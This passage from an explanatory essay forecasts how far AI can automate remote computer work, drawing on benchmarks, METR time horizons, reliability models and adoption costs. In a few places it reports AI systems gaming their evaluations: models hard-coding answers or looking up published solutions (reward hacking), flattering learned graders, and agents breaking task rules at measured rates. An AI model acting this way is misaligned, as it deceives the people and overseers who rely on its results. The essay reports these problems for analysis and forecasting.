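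Writing good graders is harder, because a grader checks only what its author thought of. If it checks only a table's totals, the model may learn to type them in as fixed numbers, and the table will be wrong as soon as someone adds next month's sales. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named it a top concern. One interviewee described models that searched for a published solution, or looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

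To see which jobs suit this kind of training, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model rate every task on eight qualities, such as how easily a program could check the result or simulate the setting. Payroll clerks scored 75 out of 100, while construction jobs averaged 8. Chief executives did worse than on earlier measures of exposure to AI, while power plant operators did better because software can simulate their controls. Ease of checking results was among the lowest-scoring qualities across all jobs. The scores are a language model's estimates of what looks trainable, and nobody has trained a system on most of the tasks.

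If this kind of training drives progress, AI should have improved fastest at work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a general index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. On these measures, "reasoning" models, which developers train more heavily with reinforcement learning, improved two to three times as fast as other models.

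All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though it is also a programming test. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. A change would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. But if the result is right, work must be easy to check and developers must also train models for that kind of work before progress speeds up.

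### Moravec's paradox

An older argument also predicts that computer work will be automated first. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to ...". He argued that this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, arose because evolution had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still not very good at it and find it hard.

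Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, developed the idea further in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He calculates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would take up about 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to encode a person's skills directly, so evolution could only improve how the brain develops and learns. It did so most for skills that were both ancient and important to survival. Nearly everyone is good at those skills, so they look easy. Erdil concludes that AI will tend to master a skill earlier if the best people are far better at it than the average person. He expected AI to master mathematics, the reasoning parts of research, programming, fiction and much of senior management before car repair, plumbing and surgery.

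Office work also includes things that people find easy. An accountant notices that an invoice looks odd, remembers what the client said in March and finds the right button in a badly designed program. Job advertisements leave these abilities out because every applicant has them. If Moravec was right, they could be harder to automate than the accounting itself.

Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, rejects Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it seems true only because researchers ignore most tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, so neither makes an interesting research project. He suggests that a lack of ways to check answers may be what limits AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and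 get an immediate result from each, but there is no such check for legal arguments, as Suleyman's interviewer also said.

Erdil's and Narayanan's explanations both fit the rapid progress in programming and mathematics, but they differ on fiction. Erdil's implies that fiction should be relatively easy to automate, because evolution has had little time to optimise humans for writing it, while Narayanan's implies that it should be harder, because no program can mark it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models optimised for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. For writing, the ability to check results seems to predict progress better than evolutionary history does.

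### Agency, long context and perception

Erdil accepts that AI will eventually do all remote work, and he co-founded a company, Mechanize, to bring that about. But he thinks full automation could take decades, because the abilities AI still lacks are of the kind Moravec described. They include agency (working towards a goal without supervision), handling long context (a large amount of information at once), and multimodal skill (working with images and sound as well as text).

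In an interview with Patel in April 2025, Erdil illustrated the problem with the video game Pokémon Red. Anthropic's Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played the game itself, it got stuck there for 48 hours. Erdil also argued that people underestimate how much a job involves. Booking flights and hotels, for example, takes up only a small part of a travel agent's day. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink nevertheless place travel agents among the ten occupations best suited to training. Their score covers all the tasks that O\*NET lists for the job, not just bookings, but the list can include only tasks that somebody thought to write down.

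His co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, tried to estimate how much is left. Over the previous decade, AI gained roughly one major ability every three years (first games, then language, then reasoning), and each took about a thousandfold increase in computing power. Besiroglu thought computing power might grow only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before its cost became a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more major ability, but at least three seemed to be missing.

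Patel replied that reasoning had also looked like a huge problem, until developers got it by adding about 1 per cent more computing power to an existing language model. Agency might turn out to need just as little extra computing power. Besiroglu answered that this step looks easy only in hindsight, because it relied on years of work on the underlying models. Counting abilities is not very informative either way, since someone who counted "language" as five abilities would get a different rate.

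More recent evidence favours Patel on long tasks, at least in software. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that an existing model, after further training on 1,700 programming tasks, completed 5 of 20 software projects that take several hours, up from 1 before the training. None of the training tasks were that long. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly learned to see work through to the end, since it already had most of the technical knowledge.

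Erdil also expects computers' speed advantage over people to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but in early 2025 they were less than ten times faster at agentic tasks such as compiling a research report. To automate all remote work, he argues, AI systems would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replaced, or roughly one H100 chip per worker. Barnett's estimate of 250 million chips for ten billion digital workers assumes 40 workers per chip. If Erdil is right, premise 3 would fail for a while even after premise 2 had come true, because AI systems would be able to do the work but there would be too few chips to run them.

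One reply is that developers can train a system once and then make unlimited copies of their best one. Erdil agrees that this will matter eventually. But in early 2025 the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, close to the world's average output per person, and the figure had not risen since the launch of ChatGPT. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much work the chips did, because competition can keep prices far below the value of the work.

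### Tacit knowledge and learning on the job

People often can't explain how they do their work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi said in the 1960s that we know more than we can tell, and the economist David Autor later used this idea to explain why software built on explicit rules had taken over calculation and filing but not work that required judgement.

Machine learning has largely overcome this obstacle, because it needs examples instead of rules. A 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, and Epoch AI notes that generative AI overturned that assumption. But much tacit knowledge applies to a single workplace, and there may be too few examples of it to train a model.

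Patel thinks people are useful partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each small task they do. He gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told them that this was a textbook problem and that he could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small tasks that also depend on local habits.

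Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that the broader problem, which Legg also named, is that language models don't learn on the job. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. A human editor might start out no better but would learn from his reactions, whereas with a model he could only rewrite the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

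Some replies challenge Patel's example. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Patel's hundred hours were nothing compared with the work someone could put into such tools. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, writes in a comment reproduced with the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay that ordinary fine-tuning, or extra training on a narrow task, would probably fix the podcast problems, and that AI was failing at most useful work for other reasons, such as agents being confused. Both may be right about podcasts, but what they propose requires an engineer, whereas a new employee needs only feedback to improve.

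Greenblatt's stronger, more general reply is that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from a few examples, but they are improving at both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, describes a cruder solution in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on what it did at work. He also expects automated AI research to speed up the search for better methods. In mid-2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028, while Patel gave the same odds for 2032.

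Patel later argued that developers' spending supports his view. Developers were paying for imitations of web browsers and spreadsheets for models to practise on, which would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills on the job. One reply is that teaching common software once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but not for a particular company's practices.

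By June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel was taking seriously another possibility, that a model could keep in its context the six months of experience an employee might need to become useful. An hour of screen recording comes to about a million tokens, the units in which models process information, so six months of full-time work would produce about a billion. Storing them would take more than 300 terabytes of memory at the rate Patel gives for Meta's Llama 3 70B, an older model. Text takes far less space, and newer model designs compress what they store.

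Patel prefers a method called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the original model to match the predictions of a version that has the whole session in its context. The model keeps what was useful without memorising the transcript, and the method needs no grader. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI system for a week and give it a thumbs up, and the developer would then build the week's lessons into the model. This is speculation, but it relies on a method that can already be described.

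### Work with no clear measure of success

Some computer-based work is hard to train for even if a system learns quickly. Patel asks how anyone would train an AI system to win court cases or build a business. The result may take years, and nobody can simulate a jury or run the same lawsuit a thousand times to find out which argument made the difference. He therefore thinks that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. This would explain why AI got better at programming faster than at using ordinary websites. A program can easily confirm that an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, although developers can build an imitation of the site.

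One way around this is to train a second model as the grader. Developers show it many pairs of answers, along with which answer people preferred, and it learns to predict those preferences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers used programs to mark code and logic, and a learned grader for tasks that no program could mark. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that a model can flatter a learned grader but not a program running tests. For example, a confident legal memo might score well even if it cites an invented precedent.

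Skills learned on checkable tasks might also carry over to other work. Patel describes this as the AI companies' main bet. The model trained on 1,700 programming tasks also improved on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, and the title of *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports a gain across fields. But software tests have checkable answers too, so these results don't show that the skills carry over to tasks without them.

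Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this more directly by training copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, and another trained on open-ended conversation, with a learned grader scoring its responses.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Conversation with a learned grader |
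|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, but it still fell well short of the model trained on conversation. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored no better than about 30 per cent on AlpacaEval. The model trained on conversation did about as well at mathematics and programming as the one trained on mathematics. The models were tiny by current standards. Another language model judged the conversations, and it may share the learned grader's biases, which would exaggerate the gap in conversation.

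The best evidence from ordinary work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT researchers that found AI improving broadly and without sudden jumps. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of how AI systems handled written tasks from their own fields. Most of these tasks had no single right answer. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of answers that a manager would accept without changes rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. AI has therefore also improved at work that a program cannot check.

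The study is less informative about the hardest cases. It included only tasks on which a language model seemed likely to save time, and it gave the systems a written description of each one. A worker rating a legal memo can judge whether it looks good enough to send, but not whether it would have won the case. Even by that standard, legal work had the lowest success rate of any field, at just under 50 per cent.

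## How well AI systems do computer work now

The workers in the MIT study rated single pieces of writing. Computer-based jobs often require more, such as a finished animation or a working program that a client has to accept. Some newer tests come closer to this. AI systems' results on them range from matching experts to failing completely, mostly because the tests cover different kinds of work.

### Freelance projects

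The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 2. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it mostly from work that freelancers had already sold. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few big jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

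For each project, an AI agent receives the brief and the files the freelancer started from, and must produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare its version with the freelancer's. They vote on whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The evaluators don't use a detailed checklist, because in early trials a design could meet every point and still fall short of professional standards.

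In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. These were mostly small jobs, together worth only 1.2 per cent of the total value. Many failures were obvious. Agents delivered 8-second videos when the brief asked for 8 minutes, and drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. More than a third of the deliverables were incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that meant looking closely at a building or playing a game.

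Scores have since risen quickly:

| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1 per cent. Anthropic published the November scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Center for AI Safety also gave the mid-2026 models stronger scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work, so better models don't explain the whole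 rise.

The index leaves out much remote work. Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied most of the projects, has 64 categories, and the researchers ruled out 21 of them at the start. They excluded work with a physical part, such as local photography; work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking; and work that involves dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. Every brief had to contain all the necessary information, so agents never had to clarify a vague request.

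These exclusions probably make the index easier than remote work in general, but leaving out back-end programming (work on the parts of a website that visitors don't see) makes it harder, because AI is unusually well suited to that work. The researchers excluded it because their viewing software couldn't display it.

An automation rate of 41 per cent could already be worth a lot, even though most projects still fail. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average to reach a verdict. A client who could judge that fast might try an agent first on an 11-hour job and hire a freelancer only if the result was bad. However, the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's version, which a client would not have. Their 94 per cent agreement rate also comes from a time when almost every project failed, which made it easy to agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall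 as the agents' work becomes more complex.

### Office documents and software tools

AI systems do far better on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations. A typical task is to produce a legal brief, spreadsheet or care plan from supplied files. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI system's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

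OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its model GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 per cent of these comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts this as parity with industry experts and says that Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, probably does better.

Yet GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Each GDPval task is one well-described piece of work, usually involving text or figures. The index's freelance projects take people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier tests, and many require video, sound or 3D models. A system can therefore write a report as well as a consultant does but be unable to make a promotional film. Premise 2 would already be close to true if computer-based work consisted only of GDPval tasks.

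Agents also score low on tests that require them to operate several programs. LLM Stats' *AutomationBench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 0.174 out of 1 on a test of multi-step workflows. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that the same model failed all of the hardest tasks in ALE, a test for agents that use a computer as a person would. Both results may be out of date, since Fable 5.2 completes more than 2.5 times as many freelance projects as Fable 5 did.

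### The time horizon

All these tests give a percentage, which depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the idea, observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. If so, a task's length should be a good guide to whether an agent can finish it.

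METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists first do the tasks against the clock. METR averages their successful times, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. An agent then tries each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

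P(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling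 time of about 3.5 months since 2024, and Faisal's more recent figure is 3.6 months.

An AI with a week-long horizon can't necessarily do a week of any given job, because METR's tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and computer security. The people who set the times were also new to each task, as a contractor would be on the first day. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems in its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that takes a newcomer five hours may therefore take an hour or less for the employee who would normally do it.

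Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that flaws in METR's measurements make them nearly worthless. By Witkin's count, METR had completion times from only about three successful human attempts at each of its main tasks, mostly by people in its own professional network. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness, although it also offered bonuses for speed. On the messier half of the tasks, which were most like real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time.

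A common reply is that the trend matters more than the exact times. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform, because a specialist's advantage over a newcomer could be much greater on long tasks than on short ones.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this dispute by rerunning METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the individual figures. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

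Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in horizons took relatively little improvement in ability. This doesn't apply to recent growth, which has been well above 30 minutes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale of AI ability has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether a given advance was large or small.

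### Why ability is getting harder to measure

METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR was running out of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Tasks that short can't show whether an agent's time horizon is 20 hours or 60.

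The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals had long been too wide to distinguish models of clearly different ability, such as GPT-4 and the much better Claude Sonnet 3.5.

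Longer tasks are expensive to add. Witkin says METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, before bonuses. At that rate, timing three people costs $75 to $150 for a half-hour task and $6,000 to $12,000 for a 40-hour task, which some of them may not finish. As a result, METR has relied on estimated times for more of its long tasks, which adds uncertainty.

Open-ended work is harder still to measure, because no program can score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update includes longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal's working week therefore applies to software and similar tasks with checkable results,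 and there is no comparable figure for the same systems on tasks that require judgement.

### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time. How much shorter its tasks must be before it becomes dependable comes down to why it fails. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord showed that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50 per cent horizon h as its half-life:

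P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

To find the longest task an agent can do with a chosen chance of success, one solves for t:

t = h × log₂(1/P)

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, this gives:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

The agent has about a 4 per cent chance of failing in any one hour, which compounds to about a 50 per cent chance over two working days. If only one failure in a hundred were acceptable, someone would have to give the agent the work in 14-minute pieces and check each piece before the next began.

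If horizons keep growing, low reliability delays automation but does not prevent it. Under Ord's model, an agent completes a task 99 per cent of the time once its 50 per cent horizon is 69 times the task's length. Growing the horizon that much takes about six doublings, which is 22 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or three and a half years at the older rate of one every seven months.

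The model assumes that every mistake is fatal, but careful workers notice and fix some of theirs. Ord noticed that people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, and suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon learned to correct nine in ten of the mistakes that now make it fail, its horizon would rise to 160 hours, and its 99 per cent horizon would rise from 14 minutes to 2 hours 19 minutes.

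Reliably checking the finished work helps even more. Suppose an agent makes three independent attempts and a test identifies any that succeeded. On a 16-hour task, where each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The 99 per cent horizon rises to about five and a half hours. Automatic tests therefore help programming agents at work as well as in training.

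Real agents are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, was 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR initially published a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes.

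Much of GPT-5's failure seems to come from particular tasks that it can't do, whatever their length. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had run a steady risk of failure, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

This makes repeated attempts less useful. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third never do and the rest succeed half the time, three attempts with a perfect check of the results raise the success rate from 50 per cent to only about 63 per cent. But it also lets employers work around low average reliability by finding out which tasks an agent always gets right and giving it only those. They could then fully automate some tasks long before the agent's overall 99 per cent horizon was long enough to cover them.

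METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks would ruin the result. If one task in 50 contained a mistake that made it impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent. METR's 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

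### Work that passes a test but is no use

Code that passes its tests may still be bad work. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which AI agents fix bugs in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR adds that human feedback might have made some of them acceptable, as it does for human programmers whose first version isn't good enough.

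Cognition, which makes coding agents, grades AI-written code changes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. Even in programming, about half of the best system's changes are not good enough to use as they stand.

Some agents also cheat, breaking the rules of a task to get a result. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents did this across 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates may not apply to ordinary office work, but an agent that cheats in one run out of 25 can't be 99 per cent reliable unless the cheating is caught. Cheating is harder to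 catch than a corrupted file because the result is meant to look right.

AI companies have begun to measure how their agents do on their own employees' work. Using data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
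|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with METR's estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much wider gap at 80 per cent reliability. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam derives horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about 9 minutes from Google's. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

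Naam is right that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate what agents do inside these companies, but the 80 per cent comparison exaggerates the gap. If a fifth of the requests people make at work are impossible or badly explained, no agent can reach 80 per cent on tasks of any length. OpenAI's own success rates also fall only slowly as tasks get longer. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a 46 per cent success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21 per cent on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35 per cent. This again suggests that failure depends more on what the task is than on how long it takes. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

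### Signs that the tests understate AI

Forecasters who work closely with these tests have tended to underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of her range.

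Agents have also completed some projects much longer than their measured horizons. Cotra's essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), work that would take people weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. These projects had unusually exact specifications. An agent can check whether a compiler translates a program correctly, so it can find its own mistakes and keep going. Ord's model leaves out this kind of error correction.

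AI systems are weaker at visual computer use, in which an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, but they are improving quickly. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that horizons for this kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 8 minutes. These shorter horizons were also doubling about twice a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of a little over three years.

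### One researcher's job

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to get AI agents to do three parts of his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would make in ordinary work, and judged the results by whether he would use them.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly made a site that worked and looked good. But many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing. He gave an agent a 10 per cent chance of doing the task on its first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by late 2027.

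He next asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about the results of a forecasting survey, using data he supplied. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and offered explanations without evidence. He gave about 40 comments over two rounds, as colleagues do for him. The next versions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he thought it would be easier to start again. He gave even odds that AI would succeed at this task by late 2028 or early 2029.

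The third task looks the easiest. He wanted an agent to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which takes him about two hours. Claude couldn't select and copy the whole text, and at one point began reading the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and its cursor briefly hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. He gave even odds that an agent would be able to do this task by mid-2028, a later date than he gave for the website task, even though that one would take a person several days.

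This is one person's judgement of three tasks that he chose because he expected them to be hard. The agents are also several generations old. His 10 per cent forecast for the website relied on agents reaching a horizon of about one day by the end of 2026. They have since reached about a week, so the forecast now looks too low. The test is still useful because it shows a kind of failure that a benchmark score can hide. Most graders would probably have given the article partial credit, but it saved him no work.

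He doesn't expect to lose his job by 2029, even if AI can do all three tasks by then. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions for podcast guests in advance, and an AI system may become better at that than they are. The hard part would then be following the guest's answers during the recording and asking good questions on the spot. He thinks work can keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, because people often don't discover what else a job requires until AI has taken over the part they had noticed.

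## From capable systems to fewer jobs

An employer might keep the Epoch AI researcher even if agents could do every part of his job. Premise 3 requires AI systems to be cheap and trusted enough for organisations to use them. Whether people then lose their jobs depends on what happens to prices and demand. In the US, employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind, but office work in general has not collapsed, and economists disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

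### Why a capable system may go unused

Someone usually has to check an agent's work, and that can cost more than running the agent. Suppose an accountant who costs $60 an hour takes two hours to reconcile an account, while an agent attempts it for $5 and gets it right half the time. If she can check the result in half an hour and redoes the failures herself, the average cost per account falls from $120 to $95. If checking takes an hour, the average is $125, which is more than if she did all the work herself. With the same hour of checking, an agent that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would reduce the average to $77, of which $60 would be for checking.

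Setting the system up costs money too. Thompson explains in his interview with Lorica that such fixed costs favour large firms. If connecting the agent to the accounts costs $100,000 and each reconciliation saves $25, the firm needs 4,000 reconciliations to break even. A large company might do that many in a month, but a firm that does 50 a month would need almost seven years.

Responsibility for errors is harder to price. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks* whether people should treat a system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time differently from one that is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. For a company making 200,000 salary payments a month, the first system would make 20 wrong payments a month, and the second would make one every five months. The company owes any missing wages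 either way, but with the first system it also needs someone whose job includes correcting the errors.

An agent also needs access to data and systems. It can't renew a supply contract properly if the discount agreed last year is recorded only in a buyer's notebook. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2025) found that firms which had hired more people with data-management skills before the pandemic adopted generative AI faster.

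In large organisations, people have to agree on what to automate. Goldfarb describes the head of AI at a big healthcare organisation, who used to build tools and now gets sales pitches for them from 20 or more people a week. He picks one or two. To choose well, he has to know which decisions the staff insist on making themselves, and who has the power to block a change. Coordination can also cancel out the gains from a tool that everyone likes. Thompson discusses why more AI-written code hasn't led to more software releases. Programmers who write twice as many changes won't speed up a release if the people who approve the changes were already behind.

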